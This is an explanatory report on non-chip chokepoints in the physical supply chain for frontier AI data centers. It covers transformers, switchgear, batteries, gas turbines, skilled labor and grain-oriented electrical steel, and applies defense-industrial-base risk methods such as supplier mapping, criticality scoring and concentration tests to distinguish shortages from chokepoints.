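# Chokepoints other than chips in the physical supply chain for frontier AI

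## The equipment and labor between a power plant and an AI chip

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, run in very large data centers, campuses that hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Debate about who can build such models usually starts with the chips, because a few companies make the best ones and the United States restricts their export. But powering the chips also takes equipment that chipmakers do not produce, namely transformers, circuit breakers, switchgear, batteries and often gas turbines, as well as electricians and other skilled workers to install it. Buyers now wait years for some of this equipment, which raises the question of whether any of it is a chokepoint, meaning an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute, so that whoever controls it can cut others off. A government might use a chokepoint to restrain AI development at home or abroad.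 If none of the equipment qualifies, the shortages mainly affect how fast countries can build and how badly a disruption would hurt them.

This section covers the equipment and labor between the power plant and the server rack. It leaves out computing chips and the factories that make them, which belong to a different supply chain. It includes power semiconductors, which switch and convert large currents, only where they replace a transformer.

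### From the generator to the rack

Electrical power is voltage times current, so a line at higher voltage can deliver the same power with less current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter. Grids therefore raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again for use. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data center power engineering, describes the final part of the path as a cascade in which voltage falls and current rises until the chip receives less than one volt.

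A power plant's generator turns motion into alternating current, typically at 15,000 to 25,000 volts. A step-up transformer next to the generator raises this to several hundred thousand volts. A transformer consists mainly of two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core in alternating directions, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in the other coil. If the second coil has ten times as many turns, its voltage is ten times as high. A transmission line then carries the power to a substation at or near the data center campus.

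There the line meets a high-voltage circuit breaker, which cuts the current within a fraction of a second when a fault sends a surge through it. At such voltages, current keeps flowing between the breaker's contacts as an arc after they open, and the breaker has to extinguish the arc, often with an insulating gas. Next comes the substation transformer, which lowers the voltage to the medium range, commonly 34,500 volts or less. It is a large power transformer, custom-built and often weighing hundreds of tons.

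Medium-voltage switchgear splits the supply among the buildings and lets staff isolate one circuit without cutting power to the rest. It consists of rows of metal cabinets that hold breakers, switches and controls. Smaller transformers at each building lower the voltage again, to a few hundred volts.

The next piece of equipment is the uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries take over at once if the grid fails and carry the load until backup generators start. Batteries can also smooth the swings in power demand that AI training causes. During training, thousands of processors perform the same computation in step, so their power draw rises and falls together. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity within a second, which would be more than 500 megawatts on a 1,000-megawatt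 campus. According to Song and colleagues, Denmark's grid operator lets a large load change by at most 60 megawatts per minute, and Alberta's allows 10. Batteries can absorb the difference, and the IEA thinks data centers worldwide could hold 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

Power finally reaches the rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. The rack's power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to the level the chip uses. This design is now changing because a one-megawatt rack at 48 volts needs roughly 20,000 amperes, and conductors thick enough to carry that barely fit. At 800 volts, the same rack needs 1,250 amperes. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, reports that distributing 800-volt direct current takes 45% less copper than distributing the 415-volt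 alternating current it would replace.

The redesign also creates an opportunity to use solid-state transformers. An ordinary transformer works at the grid's 50 or 60 cycles per second, which requires a bulky core. A solid-state transformer uses power semiconductors to switch the current at a much higher frequency, so a far smaller core can transfer the same power. Song and colleagues survey a power path that starts at the medium-voltage connection, so the solid-state transformer would compete with the smaller transformers on the campus, not the huge one at the substation.

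Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes the usual cooling system, in which liquid coolant runs through metal plates in the servers and then passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The pumps, chillers and cooling towers draw on the same power supply as the computers. The backup generators stand outside and are most often diesel.

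Line workers string the lines that connect the site to the grid, and heavy-haul and rigging crews set the large transformers on their foundations. Electricians pull and connect the cable, pipefitters and welders build the cooling loops, and technicians test the breakers and relays before the site starts up. Grid operators need many of the same workers for their own lines and substations, which is one reason Song and colleagues count labor as a bottleneck on both sides of the grid connection.

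### A 1-gigawatt campus

A watt measures the rate of energy use, and a gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). If a household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day, Ostrovsky's figure, a steady gigawatt would supply about 830,000 American homes. Some published equivalents are much lower. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) equates the 1.2 gigawatts of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with 313,000 homes, apparently because it compares peak loads rather than averages.

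Manufacturers rate transformers in volt-amperes rather than watts. Some equipment in an alternating-current system draws current slightly out of step with the voltage. The out-of-step part does no useful work but still heats the transformer's windings, so the transformer must be large enough to carry it. Multiplying volts by amperes gives the total load in volt-amperes, and one million volt-amperes is one megavolt-ampere (MVA). The power factor is the share of the total load that does useful work.

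Take a campus that draws 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, at a power factor of 0.95:

1,000 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053 MVA

The campus needs the capacity of 3.5 substation transformers rated at 300 MVA each, so it has to install four. If one fails, the remaining three can carry only 900 MVA, and the operator has to shut down about 145 megawatts of load, perhaps for a very long time because replacements arrive slowly. The sensible order is therefore four units plus a spare.

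Closer to the chips, the equipment is smaller and there is more of it. At 34,500 volts, 1,053 MVA comes to about 17,600 amperes. If each feeder circuit carries 1,200 amperes, the switchgear needs at least 15 feeders, each with its own breaker. If each building-level transformer handles 3 MVA, the campus needs about 350 of them. One late 3 MVA transformer delays about 0.3% of the campus, while one late substation transformer can delay a seventh of it, even with the other three running at their limit.

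The number of transformers also depends on whether a company's stated power capacity covers the whole facility or only its computing hardware, known as IT power. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, puts the IT power of the largest current site, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. To estimate a whole facility's peak power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for most others. That gives New Carlisle about 1,244 megawatts, or 1,310 MVA at the same power factor, which would require five 300 MVA transformers and a spare. Epoch AI's IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, a range that corresponds to between four and seven transformers, before spares.

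Only part of the IT power reaches the AI processors. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts their share at about 40% of a site's total power, or 400 megawatts in the 1-gigawatt example. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, conversion losses and cooling, and that power needs the same transformers and breakers upstream.

### Grid supply and behind-the-meter power

A data center campus must go through interconnection to get grid power. The grid operator simulates how the new load would change power flows during peak demand and works out which lines or substations need upgrades, and a utility builds them. Song and colleagues put data center construction at 18 to 36 months and the grid work at 5 to 10 years.

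In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 gigawatts of connections in ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, whose record demand was then 85.9 gigawatts. Much of the requested capacity will never be built. Works in Progress describes the backlog of requests as mostly phantom projects, since developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for one project.

Sources disagree about whether the US is short of electricity or only of the grid capacity to deliver it. Works in Progress argues that America has the power but cannot get it to the data centers. Gallino, an operations researcher at Wharton, also sees a shortfall in generation. In PJM, the largest US grid, data centers are on course to add five to seven gigawatts of demand a year, while new supply adds only two to three. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an operator has to plan for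 the worst hours of the year, and much of the system sits idle at other times. One analysis cited by Song and colleagues concludes that the US could connect 76 gigawatts of new load if that load cut back slightly at peak times. Ostrovsky puts the reduction at 0.25% of annual consumption, but objects that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

The alternative is behind-the-meter power, which the data center generates on its own site. When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. xAI planned to keep the turbines only for emergencies once the grid connection was ready.

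A campus that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for a transmission line, and if its generators feed it at medium voltage, it may not need large substation transformers. It still needs switchgear, smaller transformers, batteries and cooling, and the developer now has to find turbines. The site needs spare turbines because it has no grid to draw on when one breaks down or needs maintenance. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators for the 1-gigawatt campus.

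Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the planned on-site gas projects for US data centers. The IEA expects such plants to supply perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that they are a faster way to get power at scale while turbines are scarce. Developers who build on-site plants therefore seem to be waiting for different equipment rather than avoiding the shortage. Most still want a grid connection eventually.

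### How much power AI draws

Forecasts use two easily confused units. Gigawatts measure capacity, the most that sites could draw at one moment, while terawatt-hours measure the energy they use over a year. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner of 132 gigawatts and 565 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centers in 2026. Spread evenly over the year, that energy averages about 64 gigawatts, roughly half the capacity figure. The capacity figure is the relevant one for transformers and switchgear, because they have to withstand the peak.

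Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. The agency had projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports a newer projection of roughly 1,000. Consumption at AI-focused sites is growing faster. It rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA projects that it will triple between 2025 and 2030.

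Epoch AI estimates that AI alone required about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplies the number of AI chips sold by the major manufacturers by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. This assumes that every chip runs at full power at once, so the estimate is a better measure of the equipment AI needs than of the electricity it uses. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports an IEA count of 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of more than half a gigawatt each. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028.

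Forecasters disagree about how far this will go by 2030. Ostrovsky extends the trend to 100 gigawatts for AI data centers in the United States alone. The IEA projects 1,000 terawatt-hours for all data centers worldwide, which averages 114 gigawatts. Both can be true only if AI sites run well below capacity or other data centers hardly grow. Part of the gap comes from the IEA's judgment that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chipmaking have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

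### A small part of the bill

All this equipment makes up a modest share of the cost of an AI data center. Song and colleagues list construction costs around Dallas of $10 million to $11 million per megawatt, which would put a 1.2-gigawatt campus at $12 billion to $13 billion. The Stargate campus in Abilene, which is that size and on the same Texas grid, will cost well over $40 billion according to Works in Progress. That total almost certainly includes the computers, and if so, construction is less than a third of it. Electrical equipment is a smaller share still, because construction also covers the buildings, cooling and labor. A third is a rough upper limit, since the two sources may not count megawatts the same way.

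The large transformers are a very small part of a campus's cost. Even at a high estimate of $20 million for each 300 MVA unit, the five in the example would cost $100 million, or 0.3% of the $33 billion that a 1-gigawatt campus would cost at Abilene's rate. If the campus holds $20 billion of computers that lose their value over five years, each idle day wastes about $11 million. An operator could therefore pay double for one transformer and still come out ahead if the whole campus started two days sooner.

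Higher prices will therefore do little to discourage AI companies from buying. Ostrovsky makes the same argument about electricity itself, reasoning that a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. A rich buyer can outbid a utility or a factory for the next available transformer, but a higher bid does not increase the number of transformers, or of electricians to connect them, this year.

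## How defense planners tell a shortage from a chokepoint

An AI company that needs a transformer can outbid a utility for it, but money may not help if a foreign government forbids the factory to ship. Military planners have spent decades learning to tell these cases apart, because armed forces depend on thousands of suppliers that they don't own and often haven't heard of. A country's defense industrial base is the firms, workers and materials behind its military production, down to the smallest supplier. The methods planners use to find weak points in it also work for data center equipment, with a few changes.

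### From shortage to leverage

In a shortage, demand exceeds supply at current prices, so buyers wait or pay more. A bottleneck is the input that limits total output now, so that more of any other input would not help. Several inputs can be short at once while only one of them is the bottleneck. Suppose developers want to build 30 gigawatts of data centers in a year. Manufacturers can deliver transformers for 20 gigawatts, utilities can connect 15, and electricians can wire 18. If every campus needs all three, output is the smallest of the three figures:

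min(20, 15, 18) = 15 gigawatts

Developers are waiting for transformers, but doubling the supply would not add any capacity. Faster grid connections would help, but only up to 18 gigawatts, because there are too few electricians to go beyond that.

The economist Dana Golden makes the same point in *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem* by imagining a genie who gives the US grid unlimited transformers, then unlimited gas turbines and quick permits. Golden concludes that the country still could not build all the data centers it wants, because it would next run short of converters, inverters and other power electronics. Any input can be tested this way, by imagining an unlimited supply of it and asking how much output would rise. Golden's examples fit the grid better than AI, since several of the parts are for long-distance direct-current lines, which a data center campus can often do without.

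An input is a chokepoint only if someone can use control of it to cut others off. Electricians can be a bottleneck without being a chokepoint, because they work for many contractors and nobody can order them all to stop. An input can also be a chokepoint when there is no shortage, as when a sole supplier fills every order on time but could stop at any moment.

Vulnerability is the harm a buyer would suffer if supply stopped, whether deliberately or by accident. A buyer with a full warehouse may face a chokepoint but suffer little for a while. The Department of Defense's *Assessing and Strengthening the Manufacturing and Defense Industrial Base* (2018), a review that President Trump ordered in Executive Order 13806, gives the example of the glass at the core of American night-vision tubes. One German supplier makes the glass in a batch every few years to refill a US stockpile. A cutoff just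 after a delivery would do no damage for years. The department still counts the glass as a vulnerability, which is reasonable because the stockpile would eventually run out.

A party has leverage if it can change another's behavior by threatening to withhold something, and can bear the consequences of withholding it. A buyer can be very vulnerable without anyone having leverage over it. The 2018 review describes a voltage switch that every US missile uses. Its maker was five tiers below the Pentagon in the supply chain. In 2017 the foundry that made the switch's chip changed owners and was due to close. The switch maker's customer placed a final order meant to last three to five years. The Pentagon heard about it two years later, and by then it was clear that the order would last six months. Missile production was at risk, but nobody had made a threat or stood to gain a concession.

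### Copper and gallium

Golden separates chokepoints from ordinary shortages by asking what a higher price would do. In a second thought experiment, a conflict over Taiwan in 2027 closes China's metals markets to the West, and the prices of dozens of metals shoot up. Most fall back within weeks. Trading companies reroute ships toward the highest bidder, and mining projects that were unprofitable at the old prices go ahead. Golden says something very similar happened to copper in 2025, when a higher relative price drew the metal to the United States.

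By contrast, the supply of gallium, a soft metal used in some power semiconductors, is inelastic outside China, meaning that a large rise in price brings almost no extra output, at least for several years. Producers recover nearly all gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite for aluminum, so output depends more on decisions about aluminum than on the price of gallium. China makes about 99% of the world's low-purity supply. After Beijing banned exports to the United States in December 2024, the price in Rotterdam rose by more than 150%, while the price inside China fell. American production remained negligible, and one of the larger European projects has a target of only 50 tons a year by 2027.

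The copper example is a little too comforting, though. Ships that change course toward Los Angeles bring metal that another buyer had expected to receive. By Golden's figures, a new American mine takes more than 25 years on average, so in the short run a high bid mostly moves existing copper from one country to another. That is good enough for the country with the most money, but it does not end a worldwide shortage.

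### Mapping suppliers and scoring them

The price test needs a list of inputs, and the final buyer rarely has a complete one. Defense planners therefore start by mapping the suppliers. The prime contractor sells the finished weapon, its direct suppliers form the next tier, their suppliers form another, and so on. Any firm below the prime contractor is a sub-tier supplier. The Department of Defense's *Sector-by-Sector, Tier-by-Tier (S2T2) Industrial Base Review* set out to collect such data for aircraft, ships, missiles and other sectors. A similar map for a transformer would run from the transformer factory to the firm that cuts and stacks the core, then to the steel mill.

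The weakest points in a defense supply chain tend to be in its lower tiers. Hudgins (2025), in *Supply Chain Risk Management for Army Air to Ground Missile Acquisition Programs*, traced the suppliers of two Army missiles and found the prime contractors essential but financially stable. The most vulnerable suppliers were specialized lower-tier firms, such as electronics suppliers that buy on world markets and have few substitutes. The Pentagon also has less influence over these firms than over the prime contractors, because they earn very little of their revenue from the military, while the prime contractors earn more than 60% of theirs from it.

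The Pentagon then scores the criticality and fragility of what it has mapped. Criticality is how much depends on a supplier and how hard it is to replace, and fragility is how likely it is to fail. *Identifying and Mitigating Industrial Base Risk for the DoD* (Sleeper, Warner and Starns, 2014) describes ten trials of the method in 2013, on subjects from the missile sector to the F-22 fighter.

The assessment team first draws a tree of the sector's parts and decides which branches to examine. A single weapon can have thousands of parts, so the team then filters the list. One filter removes parts that matter to only one program, on the assumption that the program's managers can look after them. Another selects parts with a single source. The result is a list of pairs, each made up of a capability and a firm that supplies it.

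Experts then meet and rate every pair from 1 to 5 on each measure. After the trials the Pentagon settled on six measures of criticality:

- whether the market is purely military
- how much skilled labor the work takes
- how much defense-specific design knowledge it takes
- whether it needs special equipment or facilities
- how long it would take to restore lost production
- whether good alternatives exist

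The four measures of fragility are the firm's finances, its dependence on military sales, the number of firms in the market and reliance on foreign sources. If the experts cannot agree on a rating, the team records the riskier one. It averages the ratings and plots each pair on a chart with criticality on one axis and fragility on the other. Analysts then investigate the pairs that rate as both highly critical and highly fragile, and propose remedies.

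In the trials, the experts gave little or no weight to lead time, the time from order to delivery, which is the focus of most discussion of AI's power supply. The original scale treated any lead time over two years as a serious risk, but buyers in some sectors routinely waited three years or more and planned around it. The Pentagon dropped the measure and kept the one for restoring lost production. A data center developer who knows that a transformer takes three years can order it three years ahead. Problems arise when the wait lengthens unexpectedly or when demand grows faster than anyone planned for, as it has with AI.

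The 2018 review found nearly 300 problems in 16 sectors and grouped them into ten types of risk instead of scoring them.

| Risk type | Meaning | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Sole source | Only one supplier can make it | Chaff, the metal-coated fibers that confuse a missile's radar |
| Single source | Others might make it, but only one has qualified | A rocket propellant chemical with one domestic maker |
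| Fragile supplier | One firm is in financial trouble | A maker of helicopter castings that filed for bankruptcy |
| Fragile market | A whole domestic industry has poor prospects | Printed circuit boards, 90% of which come from Asia |
| Constrained capacity | Competing demand leaves too little capacity | Navy ship repair |
| Foreign dependency | Domestic firms make none, or too little | Night-vision glass |
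| Diminishing sources | Suppliers leave and the product becomes obsolete | The missile switch |
| Gap in human capital | Firms cannot hire or keep skilled workers | Welders and machinery mechanics |
| Eroded infrastructure | Specialized equipment wears out or disappears | Military repair depots |
| Product security | Weak protection against hacking or tampering | Drone software from a Chinese manufacturer |

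Most of these are not chokepoints. Constrained capacity is a shortage, and a bankrupt foundry is a danger to its customers even if nobody intends to harm them. The distinction between sole and single source matters for grid equipment because, even when a second factory exists, the buyer may need a year or two to test and approve its product before using it. The Department of Defense also distinguishes dependency on an ally from dependency on a rival.

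### Moran's test for foreign control

Theodore Moran (2009), in *Foreign Acquisitions and National Security*, addressed the narrower question of when a government should worry that a foreign owner might withhold a product. He was writing for officials who review foreign takeovers, and thought they asked too often whether a product was crucial. Steel is crucial, since it goes into more than 4,000 kinds of US military equipment. But a supplier can seriously harm a buyer by withholding a product only if the industry is tightly concentrated, close substitutes are few and switching is expensive. The usual test for concentration is whether the four largest firms, or the four largest supplier countries, hold at least half the market. If they hold less, the danger from foreign control is low because a buyer can go elsewhere.

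Moran applied the test to a Russian company's bid for Oregon Steel. The top four exporting countries accounted for at most 40% of the world steel trade, and about 30 countries each exported more than five million tons, so Russia could not have cut off the US steel supply by buying Oregon Steel. The result was different for steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. When Nikon tried to buy an American stepper business in 1989, it already had about half of the world market, and Canon had another fifth. The sale would have left two Japanese companies in control of nearly all the steppers American chipmakers could buy.

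A foreign supplier with the power to withhold a product may still choose not to. US chipmakers complained that Japanese firms were holding back their best equipment, but a 1991 congressional audit found no convincing support for the charge. During the Gulf War, the Commerce Department handled 91 requests to speed up military deliveries. Five involved foreign suppliers, all of which cooperated. In one case Moran describes, however, the Japanese government used its authority over Kyocera to make the company's American subsidiary withhold advanced ceramics from the Tomahawk missile program.

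The answer also depends on how narrowly one defines the market. Moran's point about low switching costs applies to ordinary steel, but transformer cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals are aligned to carry magnetic fields with little loss. China makes 56% of it, according to Golden, so the steel used in transformer cores fails the test even though steel in general passes easily. However, Golden's figure measures production, while Moran measured exports, and a country that uses most of its steel at home has less to withhold from others. The test also covers only deliberate denial, so a market can pass it and still suffer badly if a fire closes the largest plant.

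### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The Energy Department has done its own supply chain reviews, and the Department of Energy (2022) devoted one of a set of 11 to grid equipment, including large transformers. Golden borrows a scoring framework from the department and applies it to a new kind of power switch for direct-current converter stations. The framework rates three things from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so the highest possible score is 125:

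risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that the event happens in a given year. Vulnerability is how badly the event would disrupt production, and consequence is how much output and business it would affect. For Chinese restrictions on gallium, Golden rates the threat 5, which means a probability above 35% a year. Vulnerability is also 5, because the disruption would last weeks to months and hold up everything downstream. Consequence is 4, for a loss of 15% to 35% of production that would put major contracts in danger:

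5 × 5 × 4 = 100

This score applies to only one product. An ordinary transformer contains copper, steel and oil, so a gallium ban would barely affect it. The same ban would score much lower for most of the equipment on an AI campus. Golden adds that silicon carbide, another power semiconductor material, can replace gallium nitride in solid-state transformers if necessary. The department has also published a newer method, Supply Chain Readiness Levels, which REGlobal's *Risks in the Energy Industrial Base* excerpts.

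### Ranks treated as quantities

The main objection to this scoring is that the scales are ordinal, which means they rank items without measuring how far apart they are. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying or averaging the scores can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers someone chose for the steps.

Golden's other two scenarios show how easily this happens. A shortage of silicon carbide wafers scores 64, so its three ratings, each from 1 to 5, must all be 4 (4 × 4 × 4). A crisis in the Taiwan Strait scores 50, with the maximum of 5 for both vulnerability and consequence, so its threat rating must be 2. Suppose each step on the scale stands for a doubling, so that the ratings 1 to 5 represent 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

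| Scenario | Ratings | Score | Score if each step doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium restrictions | 5 × 5 × 4 | 100 | 2,048 |
| Silicon carbide shortage | 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 512 |
| Taiwan Strait crisis | 2 × 5 × 5 | 50 | 512 |

The wafer shortage and the Taiwan crisis are now tied. If the top step is worth more than a doubling, which seems plausible for a war, Taiwan moves ahead, even though the facts have stayed the same throughout.

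Averaging has a different flaw, which is that it can hide a high rating on one measure. An input that rates 5 for lack of alternatives and 1 on the other five measures of criticality averages 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, which looks safe even though nothing can replace it. This could happen with large transformers because they are an ordinary commercial product, and under the Pentagon's method a civilian market lowers an input's criticality rating.

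The weights are judgments too. Sleeper and colleagues weighted the measures equally because they lacked the data to do otherwise, though they suspected from the start that this was wrong. They can fairly reply that it hardly mattered, because the items in the high-risk corner stayed there when they combined the trials and cut the number of measures. They also meant the method as a quick filter for deciding what to investigate, which requires only a roughly correct order. Their evidence that the order is correct is weaker, since it consists largely of asking the experts who had done the scoring whether the results looked right. Hudgins, using the same method a decade later, still had to fall back on qualitative judgment because lower-tier suppliers disclose so little. Later events don't provide much of a check either, because according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, neither the Pentagon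 nor Congress has enough information to tell whether efforts to reduce these risks have worked.

Analysts who worry about a different danger rank components differently. In *Electrotech Moneyball*, Benich, Stewart and Krejsa rank energy and AI components largely by how digitally connected they are, because they worry about sabotage through software as well as interrupted supply. They would keep tight domestic control over a battery's management software but continue buying commodity cells from around the world, even from less trusted sellers. A planner worried only about a cutoff might well reverse those priorities. Like the defense planners, Benich and colleagues rank components because a government that treats every one as an emergency will protect none of them well.

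### The transformer investigation and RAND's study

The most detailed official study of electrical transformers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2021), weighed factors listed in law rather than calculating a score. It reports the results of an investigation that the Commerce Department opened in May 2020 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security after such an investigation. Investigators sent a mandatory survey to 87 companies, asking about production, imports, spare capacity, staffing and finances. The factors they weighed include the domestic capacity that defense requires, the effect of foreign competition and the loss of skills and investment. The law sets no threshold for how much importing is too much.

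Investigators found a threat to national security in three products: large power transformers, finished steel cores, and the thin steel sheets, called laminations, that make up a core. Imports supplied more than 80% of the large transformers that Americans bought, 88% of the laminations that the surveyed companies bought, and about 75% of one common type of core. Investigators found no such threat in smaller transformers, and imports accounted for less than a quarter of consumption of the liquid-filled types. The 350 or so building-level transformers on a 1-gigawatt campus are in this smaller size class, though their American makers relied heavily on imported cores and steel.

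At the time, American factories for large transformers were running at less than 40% of capacity, and buyers could get enough transformers by importing them. The investigation had found a vulnerability before there was a shortage. Domestic plants met nearly 20% of demand using nearly 40% of their capacity, so in an emergency they could have met roughly half by running at full capacity.

It is less clear whether the investigation found a chokepoint. More than 95% of the imported cores and laminations came from Canada and Mexico, and Mexico was the leading foreign source of large transformers. Neither country is likely to cut off the United States. The steel in the cores is a bigger worry, since neither neighbor made any and some of what they used came from China and Russia. The United States had one producer left, which was losing money on it. But the law directs investigators to ask whether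 domestic capacity is sufficient, and a country can fall well short of that while buying from many friendly sellers. Moran's questions about concentration and switching costs played only a minor part in the finding.

After an earlier investigation, the government put a 25% tariff on most imported steel in 2018, partly to protect the domestic maker of electrical steel. The later investigation found that this had an unintended effect. The tariff raised costs for American companies that cut the steel into cores, but it did not apply to finished cores from abroad. Core imports rose from $22 million in 2015 to $167 million in 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the tariff one of several causes. The tariff had helped push core production out of the country, and the steelmaker lost customers as a result.

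The report offered seven options, including tariffs, a stockpile and loans to modernize steel production. It favored an agreement under which Canadian and Mexican factories would buy more American steel. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021), from a law firm, says that President Trump took no action before the legal deadline and that the report did not come out until July 2021. The trade publication Power Transformer News complained that the report was heavily redacted and paid too much attention to steel parts at the expense of the transformer industry. The redactions prevent outsiders from checking some details, such as how much of its capacity the last American steelmaker was using.

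The more recent *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, published in June 2026 by RAND's center on AI and security, deals with AI directly and examines which electrical equipment data centers need and where its supply is vulnerable. It separates equipment for grid-connected sites from equipment for behind-the-meter power and off-grid plants. This is useful because a turbine shortage can stop an off-grid site while a grid-connected one goes ahead. RAND also measures the vulnerabilities against whether the US grid can meet AI's demand by 2030, whereas neither a five-point scale nor a Section 232 finding includes a date or a quantity.

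### Five questions for each input

Since no single score does the job, it is safer to keep the parts separate and ask five questions about each piece of equipment.

1. How concentrated is its supply? The count should cover firms and countries at every tier, for the narrowest product that the buyer can actually use. Counting all steel would hide the problem with electrical steel.

2. How replaceable is it, and how soon? The answer should be a length of time. It includes the stock on hand, the months it takes to approve a new supplier, and any redesign that avoids the input altogether.

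3. Who has jurisdiction? The largest American producer of big transformers in 2020 was a Korean-owned plant in Alabama, which has to obey US law but whose parent also answers to Seoul. At the other extreme, a single government-owned plant in Tennessee makes most US military explosives. Demand outran its capacity in 2016, and it was certainly a bottleneck, but no foreign government could have used it against the United States.

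4. How specific is it to AI? The Pentagon asks whether a product is purely military because civilian customers keep a supplier in business. For a government that wants to restrain AI, the civilian customers are an obstacle. It cannot cut off another country's supply of ordinary transformers without also cutting off hospitals and factories.

5. Does it limit output now? This is the genie's question, and it concerns what happens when supply grows. The first two questions concern what happens when supply disappears. An input can be plentiful today, so that more of it would add nothing, and still bring construction to a halt if someone took it away.

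## Transformers and electrical steel

Almost every account of AI's trouble getting power mentions large power transformers. Western buyers wait two years or more for the biggest ones, and only one company in North America makes the electrical steel for their cores. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Grid Supply Chain Review* (2022) estimates that over 90% of the electricity Americans use passes through at least one large transformer, which the department defines as a unit of 100 MVA or more.

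### Inside the tank

A transformer's coils and core sit in a steel tank full of oil. On a 60-hertz grid, the core's magnetism reverses 120 times a second, and every reversal turns a little energy into heat. The changing magnetism also drives stray currents through the steel, which heat it further. Makers limit the stray currents by building the core from thin, insulated sheets. They limit the loss from reversals by using grain-oriented steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction, and cutting it so that this direction follows the magnetic path around the core.

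A 300 MVA transformer that wastes only 0.5% of its power still gives off about 1.5 megawatts of heat. Oil carries the heat to radiators and, with paper and board, insulates the coils. The oil has to stay dry and free of gas, because a weak point in the insulation can start an arc that destroys the machine. The largest units weigh around 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Core steel makes up about 40% of a transformer's weight, oil 19% and copper 16%, by the Department of Energy's breakdown.

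### How a factory builds one

Workers wind the copper coils by hand in a clean, temperature-controlled room. The conductor is a bundle of thin enameled strips that change places along its length so they share the current evenly. Spacers of pressboard, a dense board made from wood pulp, leave gaps for the oil to flow through. Workers then press the coils, clamp them and dry them in an oven.

A computer-controlled machine cuts the core steel into shapes that fit together with almost no air between them, since gaps would weaken the magnetism. Workers stack the sheets, bind them with epoxy, brace them with steel frames and stand the core upright. They fit two to five windings on each leg, close the top of the core with more steel and connect the windings. They dry the assembly in an oven, because the paper and board insulation absorbs water from the air and fails when damp. They then lower it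 into the tank, attach the outside connections, add the oil and check for leaks under pressure for several hours.

A finished transformer must pass electrical tests in a special bay, some at voltages well above those of normal service. The U.S. Department of Energy found that test space was a bottleneck in American factories, which use the same bays for large and small transformers. A plant with room to wind more coils can therefore be unable to ship more transformers because it has no room to test them.

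Most buyers order a transformer for a particular substation, with its own voltages, power rating and size limits. Staff must work through thousands of pages of technical, regulatory and legal documents before production can start, according to Edmonds (2026) in *I help manage one of the world’s most constrained supply chains*. Edmonds runs the North American transformer supply chain at Hitachi Energy, one of the largest makers, and reports that an AI tool has more than halved the time needed to extract the technical requirements. The company is promoting its own product, but the account suggests that paperwork causes a good part of the wait.

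Custom work is also hard to automate. In the Commerce Department's 2020 survey, US manufacturers reported trouble finding welders, coil winders and transformer testers. They also said that few colleges taught the relevant engineering and that remote factory locations deterred young workers. A company that opens a new building must therefore train people to work in it before output can rise.

### Steel with its crystals in line

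Grain-oriented steel starts as melted scrap and pure alloys, with more than 3% silicon. The silicon reduces energy losses in the core but makes the steel prone to cracking and oxidation during rolling. Small amounts of other compounds, such as manganese sulfide or aluminum nitride, control how the crystals grow. The mill reheats the cast slabs to dissolve these compounds, then hot-rolls the steel so they re-form as fine, evenly spread particles. It then trims off the cracked edges, cleans the surface, and cold-rolls the steel to its final thickness.

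The crystals line up when the mill reheats the steel. The particles keep most crystals from growing, while a few that already point the right way grow and absorb their neighbors. If the particles are too coarse or uneven, the wrong crystals grow, and the mill may not discover this until the coil is finished. Laser treatment further reduces energy losses, and a coating insulates the sheet. About 7% of the steel is lost during production. The basic steps are publicly known, but each needs tighter control than ordinary steelmaking, and the market is small for the steel industry.

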